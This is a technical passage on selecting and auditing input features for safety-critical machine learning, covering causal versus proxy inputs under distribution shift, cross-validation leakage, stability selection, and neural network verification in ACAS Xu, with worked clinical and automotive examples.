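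Nastl and Hardt say their findings contradict the idea that typical tabular data meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. They acknowledge that they probably misclassified some inputs, so they repeated the tests with single inputs removed from or added to the lists, and with 500 random subsets per task. Smaller sets significantly beat the full one in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers an online exercise correctly. In that task, accuracy at new schools improved when the model was not given the skill the exercise tested. That skill is clearly a cause of success, so this exception does not support keeping only causal inputs. Removing it may have helped because the same skill is easy at a school that has just taught it and hard at one that has not.

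They also name two cases in which causal reasoning might help. One is the pneumonia data, where asthma appeared to protect patients. The other is a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped significantly when the hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, but held up well if the researchers first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity into one input. This is weak support for causal selection, because the grouping may have worked simply by correcting for a change in how the hospital stored its data.

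### A proxy for a missing cause

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain why the causal rule can fail even though the theory is correct. In their example, two causes determine the target, and a third quantity depends on both:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y

X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives C₂ and X, but nobody measures C₁. X does not influence Y, so the causal rule would exclude it.

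With C₂ alone, the best prediction of Y is C₂. This prediction leaves out C₁ and ε_Y, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.0.

With both inputs, the model can add C₂ to X, which leaves C₁ + ε_X, a noisy reading of the missing cause. Half of that reading's variance is noise, so the best estimate of C₁ is half the reading. The prediction becomes

Ŷ = C₂ + ½(X + C₂) = 1.5 C₂ + 0.5 X

and the remaining error is ½C₁ + ε_Y − ½ε_X. Its variance is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. The proxy has cut the error by a quarter.

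Suppose X becomes noisier after the model goes into use, perhaps because a laboratory has switched to a cheaper test. If the extra noise has variance d², the model with X has an error of 1.5 + d²/4, while the error with C₂ alone stays at 2.0. Including X increases the error once d² exceeds 2, when X's noise variance has risen from 1 to more than 3.

A shift in the missing cause has the opposite effect. If the mean of C₁ rises by 2, the model with C₂ alone has no input that reflects the change, and its error rises to 2 + 2² = 6.0. X rises along with C₁, so the model with X corrects for half of the change. Its predictions are off by 1 on average, which gives an error of 1.5 + 1² = 2.5.

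| Change after training | C₂ alone | C₂ and X | C₁ and C₂, if someone measured C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The last column illustrates the guarantee. A model with both causes has the same error whatever happens, and adding X would not improve it. Measuring the missing cause, where possible and affordable, is therefore better than keeping or dropping the proxy. If C₁ is missing, a model that uses only C₂ is unaffected by changes in X but exposed to changes in C₁.

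The break-even point also depends on the training data. The model's weight on X is 1/(1 + q), where q is the average variance of the noise in X during training. In the table, q is 1 and the weight is ½. If developers had trained on a mixture of environments in which q averaged 3, the weight would fall to ¼. The error without any shift would be slightly higher, at 1.625, but including X would not increase the error until d² exceeded 6. Developers can therefore get some protection without removing the proxy by collecting training data from places where it works badly.

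This account fits the results on the 16 tasks, where the causal lists omitted many causes and the other inputs could stand in for them. However, it explains those results only by example, since Zuo and Wang did not identify the missing causes in those tasks or measure how well the other inputs represented them.

### Whether the benchmarks test the right shifts

Whether a benchmark favours keeping or dropping X depends on its test environments. In the table above, a benchmark made up of rows one and four would always favour keeping X, and one made up of row three would always favour dropping it. According to Zuo and Wang, Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many benchmarks favour ordinary training on all inputs because their shifts do not disrupt the spurious correlations this training relies on.

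Research on image recognition independently supports this. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that several well-known benchmarks change the setting without reversing the misleading correlations in the training data. In one set of satellite images, for example, the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions, but the test images are just several years newer than the training images, so a model that learned to use the region as a clue could keep using it.

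The tabular tasks look similar. The held-back environment was a different race for predicting diabetes, a different insurance type for predicting deaths in hospital, and people without a high-school diploma for predicting unemployment. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), which advocates using only causal inputs, trains on patients up to 75 and tests on older ones, and in another experiment splits patients by admission date. Splits like these change the mix of people, and perhaps some relationships, but nobody has deliberately broken the link between a proxy and the outcome. If the new environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, with the same outcome rate for each kind, the best prediction for each kind stays the same and extra inputs can only help. Nastl and Hardt offer a version of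 this argument as one possible explanation of their results.

When researchers break a correlation on purpose, the effect depends on how strong the correlation was. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports experiments that added artificial correlations to clinical data and then reversed them. Methods designed for new environments clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, the ordinarily trained model relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, these methods were far less accurate than an ordinary model trained without the artificial correlation, which is roughly what a developer would get by finding the misleading input and deleting it.

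The criticism of the benchmarks is sound. Good results on TableShift for models that use all inputs are poor evidence of how such a model will perform at a hospital where a proxy is about to fail. But the criticism does not justify using only causal inputs, because such failures may be rare and a model limited to the known causes may not be accurate enough to use. Still, the chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital are a real example of the damage a broken correlation can do, so a safety engineer cannot assume that future shifts will be as mild as those in the benchmarks.

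### Hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues point to a different weakness in the causal rule. Even an input that causes the target can lead to wrong predictions if a hidden confounder (an unmeasured factor that influences both the input and the target) differs between environments.

Suppose each extra hour of close monitoring lowers a patient's risk of death by one percentage point at every hospital. Patients at Hospital A are mildly ill and get two hours on average, and 5% of them die. Patients at Hospital B are severely ill and get ten hours on average, and 20% die. A model that fits one line through the two averages would estimate that each hour of monitoring raises the risk by almost two points. Monitoring does affect survival, so it would pass MLFS1, but the model gets the sign of the effect wrong. Adding a proxy for severity, such as the number of drugs a patient receives, would help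 correct the error even if the proxy had no effect on survival.

Reddy and colleagues simulated this kind of reversal. A regression on the causal input alone got the direction of the relationship wrong. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the input's mean and spread, corrected the direction. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved predictions further, and the model given the confounder itself performed best.

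The search for confounding also covered eight real datasets. In each, the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the target and the relationship between them all differed across environments. A shifting confounder would produce these differences, but other things could too. For example, US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the relationship between income and receiving them would differ between states even without a hidden confounder. Confounding is a plausible explanation for the benchmark results, but the data do not rule out other explanations.

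### Using causal knowledge as a guide

Developers can also use causal knowledge to favour some inputs without excluding the others. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to automated feature engineering, in which software builds new inputs from old ones, for instance by dividing heart rate by blood pressure. The system first estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the inputs into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three cooperating reinforcement-learning agents then choose a group, an operation and, if necessary, a second group to combine with the first. They earn a reward for improving validation performance and a bonus for using inputs that the graph marks as causes, so they can still choose a non-causal input if it is useful enough.

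CAFE scored best on 14 of 15 datasets in a comparison with other feature-building methods. When the inputs were artificially shifted, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest competitors. In three other tests, models trained on US census data from California were tested on Texas and Ohio, and models trained on data from 2014 were tested on 2018. CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of these tests, a similar method without causal guidance did worse than a model with the raw inputs, so automatically built features can make a model more fragile.

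To check that the graph mattered, Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the causal groups with groups based on correlation. Performance fell by 8% on a wine dataset and 3% on a house-price dataset. This supports using causal estimates as a guide, but they never compared CAFE with a model restricted to causal inputs, so the result does not settle whether to exclude the others. CAFE's main analysis also assumes linear relationships and no unmeasured confounders. Some errors in an estimated graph can be tolerated when the graph is used only to give inputs a bonus, but not when it is used to exclude them. When Nastl and Hardt ran a standard causal discovery algorithm on their unemployment task, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is plainly a result.

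### Choosing inputs for each environment

If the best set of inputs depends on the shift, a system could choose the set after seeing data from the new environment. Zuo and Wang propose a method for this, called environment-adaptive covariate selection:

1. Fit a separate predictor for each candidate set of inputs, using the combined data from all training environments.
2. Summarise the inputs in each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
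3. Measure every predictor's error in every training environment, and learn a rule that picks a predictor from the summary.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from a batch of cases and apply the rule.

The last step uses only the inputs, so it can be done without knowing any outcomes. In the example with C₁, C₂ and X, before any shift, X has variance 3 and C₂ has variance 1, a difference of 2. Extra noise in X adds d² to that difference. X stops being useful when d² exceeds 2, so the rule is to drop X when the difference exceeds 4.

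In simulations that mixed three kinds of shift, the adaptive method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping X and 3.38 for always dropping it. The gains were smaller on real data. The adaptive method predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, with each day as an environment, with an error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all inputs. A method that accepts only inputs with a stable relationship to the target found none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. For incomes in 51 US states and territories, the adaptive method was only about 0.4% better than ordinary regression, which was less than the variation between groups of states.

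A more flexible alternative adjusts the weight of every input to the environment instead of switching inputs on and off. It did better on the bicycle data, with an error of 30.4. On the income data, one version failed in Alaska, whose summary statistics lay far outside those of the training states. Its error there was 24.1, compared with 0.9 for the adaptive selection and 0.8 for ordinary regression. Switching between fixed predictors is less accurate in familiar conditions but limits how large the errors get in unfamiliar ones.

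The adaptive method fails if two different shifts look the same in the inputs. Suppose the mean of X rises by 2 and nothing else changes.

| Reason for the rise in X | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ has risen by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| The instrument that measures X reads 2 too high | 2.0 | 2.5 |

No rule based on the inputs can distinguish an instrument fault from a real rise, because the inputs have the same distribution in both cases. Keeping X raises the loss by 0.5 if the instrument is at fault and lowers it by 3.5 if the rise is real, so keeping it is better on average unless the chance of a real rise is below one in eight. Checking the instrument against a known sample would show whether it is at fault.

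The method also cannot learn when to drop a proxy if the proxy worked well in every training environment. In the simulation without training shifts, its error was the same as for always keeping X. With very noisy outcomes and only five cases per environment, it did worse than always keeping X (3.96 against 3.34). Because the method needs a batch of cases before it can choose, it cannot protect the first patient after a change. In a safety-related system, the failure analysis must also cover the rule that switches predictors.

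### A decision rule

Deciding whether to keep a non-causal input starts with identifying the shifts that could plausibly happen while the model is in use. For each such input, designers can ask what might break its link with the target and which unmeasured causes it might be a proxy for. They then need a rough estimate of how large each shift could be, because small shifts may do no harm, as with a small amount of extra noise in X in the example. They can base these estimates on past equipment changes, records from other sites, and tests that deliberately corrupt the input.

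Finally, they have to decide whether the hazard requires a low average error or a limit on the worst error. The average is a reasonable measure if errors are frequent, minor and correctable. The worst credible case matters more if one bad period at one site could injure many people. The table applies this to the example. It assumes that the proxy might break by gaining extra noise of variance 8, and that C₁ might rise by 2.

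| Credible shifts | If average error matters | If the worst case matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Keep X | Keep X |
| The proxy breaks | Keep X if the chance is below 1 in 4 | Drop X (2.0 against 3.5) |
| The missing cause shifts | Keep X | Keep X (2.5 against 6.0) |
| Either one | Weigh the two probabilities | Keep X (3.5 against 6.0) |

The causal rule would drop X in every row, but dropping X lowers the worst-case error only if the proxy can break and the missing cause cannot shift. Models are usually restricted to causes to limit the worst-case error, but when an unmeasured cause can also shift, the restricted model may have the higher worst-case error. Even if both shifts happen together, the error is 4.5 with X and 6.0 without it.

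Squared error only approximates harm, so a real decision should use the error that the hazard analysis identified. For a sepsis alert, that might be the share of septic patients it misses. Suppose a model with "admitted from a nursing home" as an input misses 20 of every 100 septic patients, but would miss 35 if the local homes changed their referral policy. Without the input, it misses 25 whether or not the policy changes. If the chance of a policy change during the model's use is 10%, keeping the input means 21.5 misses per 100 on average, which is better than 25. But if the safety requirement allows no more than 30 under any credible condition, the developers have to remove the input, because a policy change would raise the misses to 35.

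A hospital could still keep the input if it arranged for the homes to announce changes in advance and had the second model ready to take over. To justify the input, the hospital would then also have to show that this arrangement works, even when a home forgets to announce a change.

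## Choosing how many inputs to keep

After developers have removed leaking inputs and decided which proxies to accept, hundreds of columns may remain, many of which add little. Developers usually let an algorithm choose among them, which is called *feature selection*. Having fewer inputs makes a model easier to test thoroughly. But the algorithm can discard an input identified as necessary in the hazard analysis, and running it at the wrong point in development can make a useless model appear to perform extremely well.

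### Filter, wrapper and embedded methods

A *filter* scores each input without using the prediction model, for example by how strongly it correlates with the target, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A *wrapper* trains the model on many different sets of inputs and keeps the set with the lowest error. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) makes the same distinction, based on whether the selection criterion depends on the model.

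Filters are fast but can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In the York sepsis study, the hazard was a sudden change between two doses. Either dose alone might not predict harm, so a filter that scores inputs one at a time could reject both. A wrapper that tried every subset would find the pair, but 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets, so most wrappers search step by step. Forward selection, for example, repeatedly adds the input that reduces the error most. With 30 inputs, it trains at most 465 models, but it can also miss the pair because adding either dose alone might not reduce the error.

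An *embedded* method selects inputs while it trains the model. The best-known example is the lasso, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, write for a linear model as choosing the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ xᵢₖ βₖ)² + λ · Σₖ |βₖ|

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 1, coefficients of 3.0, 0.8 and −0.4 become 2.5, 0.3 and 0, so the third input drops out. With λ = 2, only the first input remains.

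Filters optimise association with the target, wrappers optimise measured accuracy, and the lasso minimises error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, so none of them optimises safety directly. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, and that 20 of the 500 take steroids and have no fever. A sepsis alert that has no column for steroid use misses all 20. Adding the column lets the alert catch 15 of them but raises accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. A wrapper that stops when the gain falls below half a percentage point would therefore leave the column out, even though the hazard analysis had identified it as necessary.

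Developers can avoid this by fixing the inputs that the hazard analysis requires and running the selection only on the others. In the lasso, they would leave the coefficients of the required inputs out of the penalty. They can also give a wrapper a better criterion, such as the number of missed cases in each group of patients, but this helps only with harms that appear in the records. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, point out that filters, wrappers and embedded methods all optimise performance on a single training distribution, which gives no assurance about performance on any other distribution.

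### Selection before splitting the data

Developers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. If they selected the inputs using all the data before doing this, every test part has influenced the model. Kapoor and Narayanan list this type of leakage as "joint feature selection".

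Suppose a dataset has ten patients and 2,000 columns of coin flips. Each column has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten diagnoses, so about two will match by luck. A developer who selects one of these and then cross-validates will get all ten predictions right, because the column already matches each patient left out. On new patients, it will be right half the time. If the developer instead repeats the selection in every round using only the nine training patients, about four columns will match all nine, but each will match the tenth patient only half the time, so the accuracy estimate will be correct on average.

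Ambroise and McLachlan showed this using measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. They shuffled the labels at random, so the genes could not predict them, and selected genes with a wrapper-like method that repeatedly discards those with the smallest weights in the model. Averaged over 20 shuffles, the cross-validated error was close to zero with 128 selected genes and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the gene selection within each round of cross-validation, the error rose to between 40% and 45%, compared with 35% for calling every sample a tumour.

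The effect is also large on real problems. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, compared the two procedures on ten public radiomics datasets. Radiomics computes hundreds or thousands of numerical features from each medical scan. The table shows the best AUC under each procedure for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Selection before splitting | Selection inside each round |
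|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (Toivonen) | 100 | 7,105 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Lung cancer (Hosny, third set) | 183 | 1,004 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Head and neck cancer (Keek) | 273 | 1,322 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Prostate cancer (Song) | 260 | 264 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The inflation tended to be larger with fewer cases per feature. The mistake remains common. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, a review of the field, warns that researchers still apply the lasso and other selection methods to the full dataset before splitting it.

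Using cross-validation scores to choose the number of inputs can inflate a model's measured performance, even when developers select the inputs correctly, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. In *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2026) selected features within each cross-validation round. He then used the scores to decide how many features to keep, from 1 to 32, and to choose the selection method, the type of model and its settings. Across 32 datasets, the winning combination had an average AUC of 0.754 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.662 on data held back from the whole process.

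Nested cross-validation largely removes this bias by making all these choices in an inner loop and measuring accuracy in an outer one. Its estimate was 0.662, the same as the result on the held-back data. Because the study tuned everything together, it does not show how much of the gap came from the number of inputs alone. The gap nearly vanished on 110 conventional datasets with few inputs, so nested cross-validation, which takes extra computation, is most useful when there are many candidate inputs and few cases.

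### Different inputs with similar accuracy

An algorithm may not have found the right inputs even if its accuracy estimate is correct. Suppose lactate and blood acidity rise and fall together and predict sepsis almost equally well. The lasso keeps lactate in one random half of the records, where lactate predicts slightly better, and keeps acidity in the other half. The two models may be equally accurate. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that repeating the selection on part of their gene data generally produces a set that shares at most a few genes with the original.

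Instability in the selected inputs matters more for a safety case than for accuracy. Each set of inputs has its own sensors, delays and ways to fail, so a model that swaps lactate for acidity after retraining needs a new hazard analysis. Two sets that perform equally well today may also differ in performance after a laboratory changes one of the tests. And if a slightly different sample of patients would have produced another set, the algorithm's choice is a weak reason for including any particular input.

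Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy, stability selection, turns this variation into a test:

1. Draw a random half of the records.
2. Run the lasso, or another selection method, on that half and note which inputs it picks.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Keep the inputs that appear in at least a fraction t of the selections.

Under two assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant inputs among those kept, E(V), has an upper limit:

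E(V) ≤ q² / ((2t − 1) · p)

Here p is the number of candidate inputs and q is the average number that the method picks from one half. With p = 100, q = 10 and t = 0.8, the limit is 100 / (0.6 × 100), or about 1.7. At most 12 inputs can reach the threshold, because 100 halves produce about 1,000 picks and an input must be picked at least 80 times to be kept.

The limit comes from pairing each half with the records left out of it. An irrelevant input has at most a 10% chance (q/p) of being selected from one half, and so at most a 1% chance of being selected from both, since the halves contain different patients. An input that appears in 80% of the selections must be selected from both halves in at least 60% of the pairs (2t − 1). If an input is selected from both halves in 1% of pairs on average, the chance that this happens in at least 60% of pairs is at most 1 in 60. With up to 100 irrelevant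 inputs, the expected number that appear in 80% of the selections is therefore at most about 1.7.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann say that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results, but the guaranteed limit on expected false selections falls from 5 at 0.6 to 1.25 at 0.9. Doubling q to 20 quadruples the limit.

The first assumption, that the selection method does no worse than random guessing, is easy to accept. The other, exchangeability, requires in effect that the method be equally likely to pick any of the irrelevant inputs. Hospital data will usually violate it, because some irrelevant inputs correlate with relevant ones. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, but reports that the limit was quite reliable in experiments with the lasso.

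*Variable selection with error control* (2011) removes both assumptions by drawing the halves in complementary pairs, but it also changes what the limit covers. In the example, 1.7 becomes the limit on selected inputs that had at most a 10% chance of selection from any one half. An irrelevant input that closely tracks a relevant one may have a higher chance, in which case the limit does not cover it. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that such an input is hardly noise. That is reasonable for a statistician, but a safety engineer would call the input a proxy and want to know about it. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) tries to exclude these inputs by adding random noise to the data as well as drawing halves.

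Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, with 4,088 genes as candidate predictors of vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples. An ordinary lasso tuned by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to enter were all unshuffled, and a version that also varied the penalty at random ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one. Shuffling removed any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production, so this was an easier problem than telling a cause from a proxy.

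Stability selection can also drop important inputs. If the lasso picks lactate in half of the runs and acidity in the other half, neither reaches 80% and the model loses both. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that one can count how often the method picks at least one member of a group of related inputs, which here would be every run.

"Irrelevant" here means that an input adds nothing to prediction in the training data. An antibiotic order is highly relevant by this definition, so it would pass at any threshold. Stability across random halves of one hospital's records is also not evidence of stability at another hospital.

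### The ACAS Xu networks

For safety assurance, the main benefit of fewer inputs is that engineers can check more of the situations the model could encounter. Testing every combination of ten values per input takes 100,000 tests for five inputs but 10²⁰ for twenty, which would take about three million years at a million tests a second. Covering every pair of values from two different inputs takes far fewer tests, since twenty inputs have only 19,000 such pairs, but it can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

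Formal verification uses software to prove that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output, or to find one that does. *Reluplex* (2017) applied it to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers had trained neural networks of under three megabytes to replace it. Running 1.5 million simulated encounters, the kind of test used for earlier versions, could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

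The system uses seven variables: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers allowed only certain values for the last two and trained a separate network for each combination, which produced 45 networks with five inputs each. Each proof then had to cover five input dimensions instead of seven, while the system as a whole still used all the variables.

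Each network has 300 nodes that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. A proof may have to cover both possibilities for every node, which means 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex handles the two possibilities separately only when it has to. The table shows seven of the ten properties that the researchers checked. A network gives each piece of advice a score, and the lowest score is best.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
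|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3 hours |
| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
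| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The other three properties each concerned one network and held for it, and the slowest proof took 50 hours. The researchers later accepted the 35 failures in the second row because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The failure in the last row confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

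These proofs concern the network, so they do not help if a sensor reports the wrong distance. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. It checked the accumulated error but did not guarantee that rounding never affected a result.

Verification tools have since been applied to much larger networks, but they verify different properties there. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of test problems, including ACAS Xu and an image classifier with 150,528 input values. For the image classifier, the tools check whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can change its label. In ACAS Xu, "an aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but nobody can write "a pedestrian is ahead" as a range for each pixel. Choosing inputs with a physical meaning therefore helps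 verification at least as much as keeping the number of inputs low. Network size also matters, and a network with few inputs can still be large. One set of problems includes networks with only two inputs and up to 67 million parameters.

Another set of problems in the competition avoids treating each pixel as an input by attaching an image generator to the network under test. The generator's five inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. The tools check that the network's estimate of the distance is close to the true one. A proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges, but someone still has to show that real camera images resemble the generated ones.

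### The chassis-control safety case

A car's chassis control can make better use of the available grip if the car can detect whether the road is dry. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues) describes a safety case by the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche for a model that does this using microphones in the wheel housings. The main requirement is that the model must not report that the road is dry when it isn't. The opposite error only makes the car more cautious.

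The team listed what affects the sound: the tyres, the road surface and the medium the sound travels through. They divided each into properties, such as the tyre's pressure, size and rubber mixture. Even this fairly simple function had too many combinations to test. Experts therefore removed combinations they had no reason to think mattered, and tested only the smallest and largest tyres. When field tests produced anomalies the listed properties could not explain, the team revised the list.

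The model receives only features computed from the sound, so these properties are not among its inputs. Removing half of the features would not change how many kinds of tyre are on the road. A short list of inputs makes the model easier to analyse, but the model still has to work in the same variety of conditions.

Burton and colleagues attribute much of the reduction in field tests to the type of model. The model compares each sound with a learned example of a dry road and reports "dry" only if the distance between the two is small enough. A small change in the features can change this distance only slightly, so tests at a few tread depths also give engineers some information about the depths in between. Engineers could also inspect the learned example. A neural network with the same inputs would have lacked both advantages, so the case is better evidence for using simple, continuous models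 than for using few inputs.

It also shows how compression can discard too much information. The team had to confirm that processing the sound did not give dry and wet roads similar features. If the processing kept only loudness, for example, a wet road at 50 km/h and a dry one at 80 km/h might both register 70 decibels, and no model could distinguish them. Burton and colleagues leave open how detailed the list of properties must be and how much testing is enough. They recommend an outside review of the safety case.

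### Accuracy and redundancy lost

Removing inputs sometimes has little effect on a model's performance. In Ambroise and McLachlan's colon data, the corrected error stayed about the same as the algorithm cut the number of genes from 2,000 to about 64, then rose sharply as it cut further. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2022) reviewed 280 models in *Comparing Machine Learning Models and Statistical Models for Predicting Heart Failure Events*. The traditional statistical models used a median of 11 inputs, and the machine learning models used a median of 62. On a measure similar to AUC, the machine learning models did better at predicting death (0.777 against 0.733) but slightly worse at predicting readmission (0.660 against 0.678).

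That comparison does not isolate the number of inputs, because the two groups also differed in method and patients. No one had tested the machine learning models on outside data, so their figures are probably too high. The strongest evidence for keeping more inputs comes from Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, in which models with every available input were the most accurate in both new and familiar environments.

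Selection algorithms also tend to remove backup inputs. Suppose two probes measure a patient's temperature with independent random errors of equal variance. Averaging them halves the error variance, but this may barely change the sepsis predictions, so the algorithm drops one probe. Both probes worked throughout the training data, so the data don't show how much a spare helps when one fails. If the remaining probe later reads three degrees low, the model has no second reading to compare it with. The system can still use the second probe outside the model to check the first, which preserves most of the safety benefit without adding an input.

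The safety requirements should therefore determine the number of inputs. For example, a requirement might allow an alert to miss at most 30 of every 100 septic patients at any hospital.

| Inputs | Missed per 100, average | Missed per 100, worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 33 |
| 15 | 20 | 27 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 |

The model with eight inputs fails, but those with 15 and 60 pass. In a hospital group with 500 sepsis cases a year, the 15-input model would miss ten more than the 60-input model. Those extra misses might be acceptable if using 15 inputs allows engineers to prove that the alert always sounds in certain dangerous conditions, or if many of the other 45 inputs come from unreliable sources. If nobody plans to use the smaller size for better testing or maintenance, the extra misses bring patients no benefit.

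### Automated selection in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to build robustness into the search itself. CAFE does so by rewarding new features built from likely causes. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues instead compare environments directly. For each set of inputs, their method measures the prediction loss in every training environment and minimises

mean loss + λ · variance of the loss between environments

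Suppose one set of inputs has losses of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 at three hospitals, and another has a loss of 0.24 at all three. The first set has a lower mean loss, 0.20, but a variance of 0.02. If sets are scored by mean loss plus λ times the variance, with lower scores better, the second set scores 0.24 for any λ. The first scores 0.22 with λ = 1 and is chosen, but scores 0.26 with λ = 3 and is rejected. The choice of λ therefore determines whether the third hospital gets a poor model. Setting a maximum loss for the worst hospital would make that decision more explicit.

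Trying every set of inputs is impossible when there are many, so the method trains a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to propose plausible sets. Malarkkan and colleagues report better accuracy under shift than lasso-type methods, tree-based methods and stability selection. However, their training environments differ mainly in P(X), so the results are weaker evidence of how the method handles changes in how inputs relate to the output. Like Zuo and Wang's adaptive method, it provides no basis for rejecting a proxy that worked in every training environment.

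A large language model can propose inputs from the column names and a description of the task. It might suggest dividing heart rate by blood pressure, a ratio that doctors already use to recognise shock but that a statistical search would have to discover from the data. But it might also suggest antibiotic orders, since published sepsis models have used them, so its proposals need the same timestamp audit as any others. A fair test under shift would need private hospital data, because a language model may have seen public datasets, and papers about them, during training.

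Tabular foundation models seem to make selecting inputs unnecessary. Developers train such a model once, on a huge number of artificial tables. The model can then take a new table with any set of columns, use its labelled rows as examples, and predict the missing labels without further training. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that had the best average rank on all 11 collections of benchmark datasets tested, ahead of other foundation models and of tree-based methods such as XGBoost.

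Half of TAFFY's artificial training tasks could mix data from up to four related environments, with deliberate shifts between them. Adding this mixture improved its average rank on one collection from 2.40 to 2.17 in a comparison with four other models. However, the main results come from standard benchmarks rather than tests in a new environment, so they do not show that the model performs better when a proxy fails. A model that accepts every column can also learn to rely on one that leaks the outcome, such as antibiotic orders.

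## Checking which inputs the trained model relies on

A sound list of inputs limits what a model can use but does not determine what it learns to use. A sepsis model might make no use of steroid prescriptions, even though the hazard analysis required them as an input. It might also depend almost entirely on a proxy that the designers had accepted as a minor aid. Either fault can occur in a model with good accuracy on held-out records, so developers must test which inputs the trained model relies on before they make claims about this in a safety case.

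### Four methods

| Method | What developers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Shuffle one input's values among the test cases and measure how much the error rises | How much does this model's accuracy depend on this input being right? |
| Ablation with refitting | Delete the input, train a new model and compare the errors | Could a model do as well without this input? |
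| Shapley values | Divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs | How much did each input contribute to this prediction? |
| Counterfactual examples | Search for small changes to one case that reverse the prediction | What would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise? |

A doctor may want to know whether a blood marker is associated with a disease, or whether a model needs the marker when it already has all the others. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that no single importance score can answer both questions.

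Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With d inputs in total, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without i

The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the model's expected output when input i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. With 25 inputs there are about 34 million sets of inputs, so software such as SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

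### Two identical inputs

Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, which has a variance of 1, and the target equals that reading. The model averages the two inputs, f = ½X₁ + ½X₂, and makes no errors.

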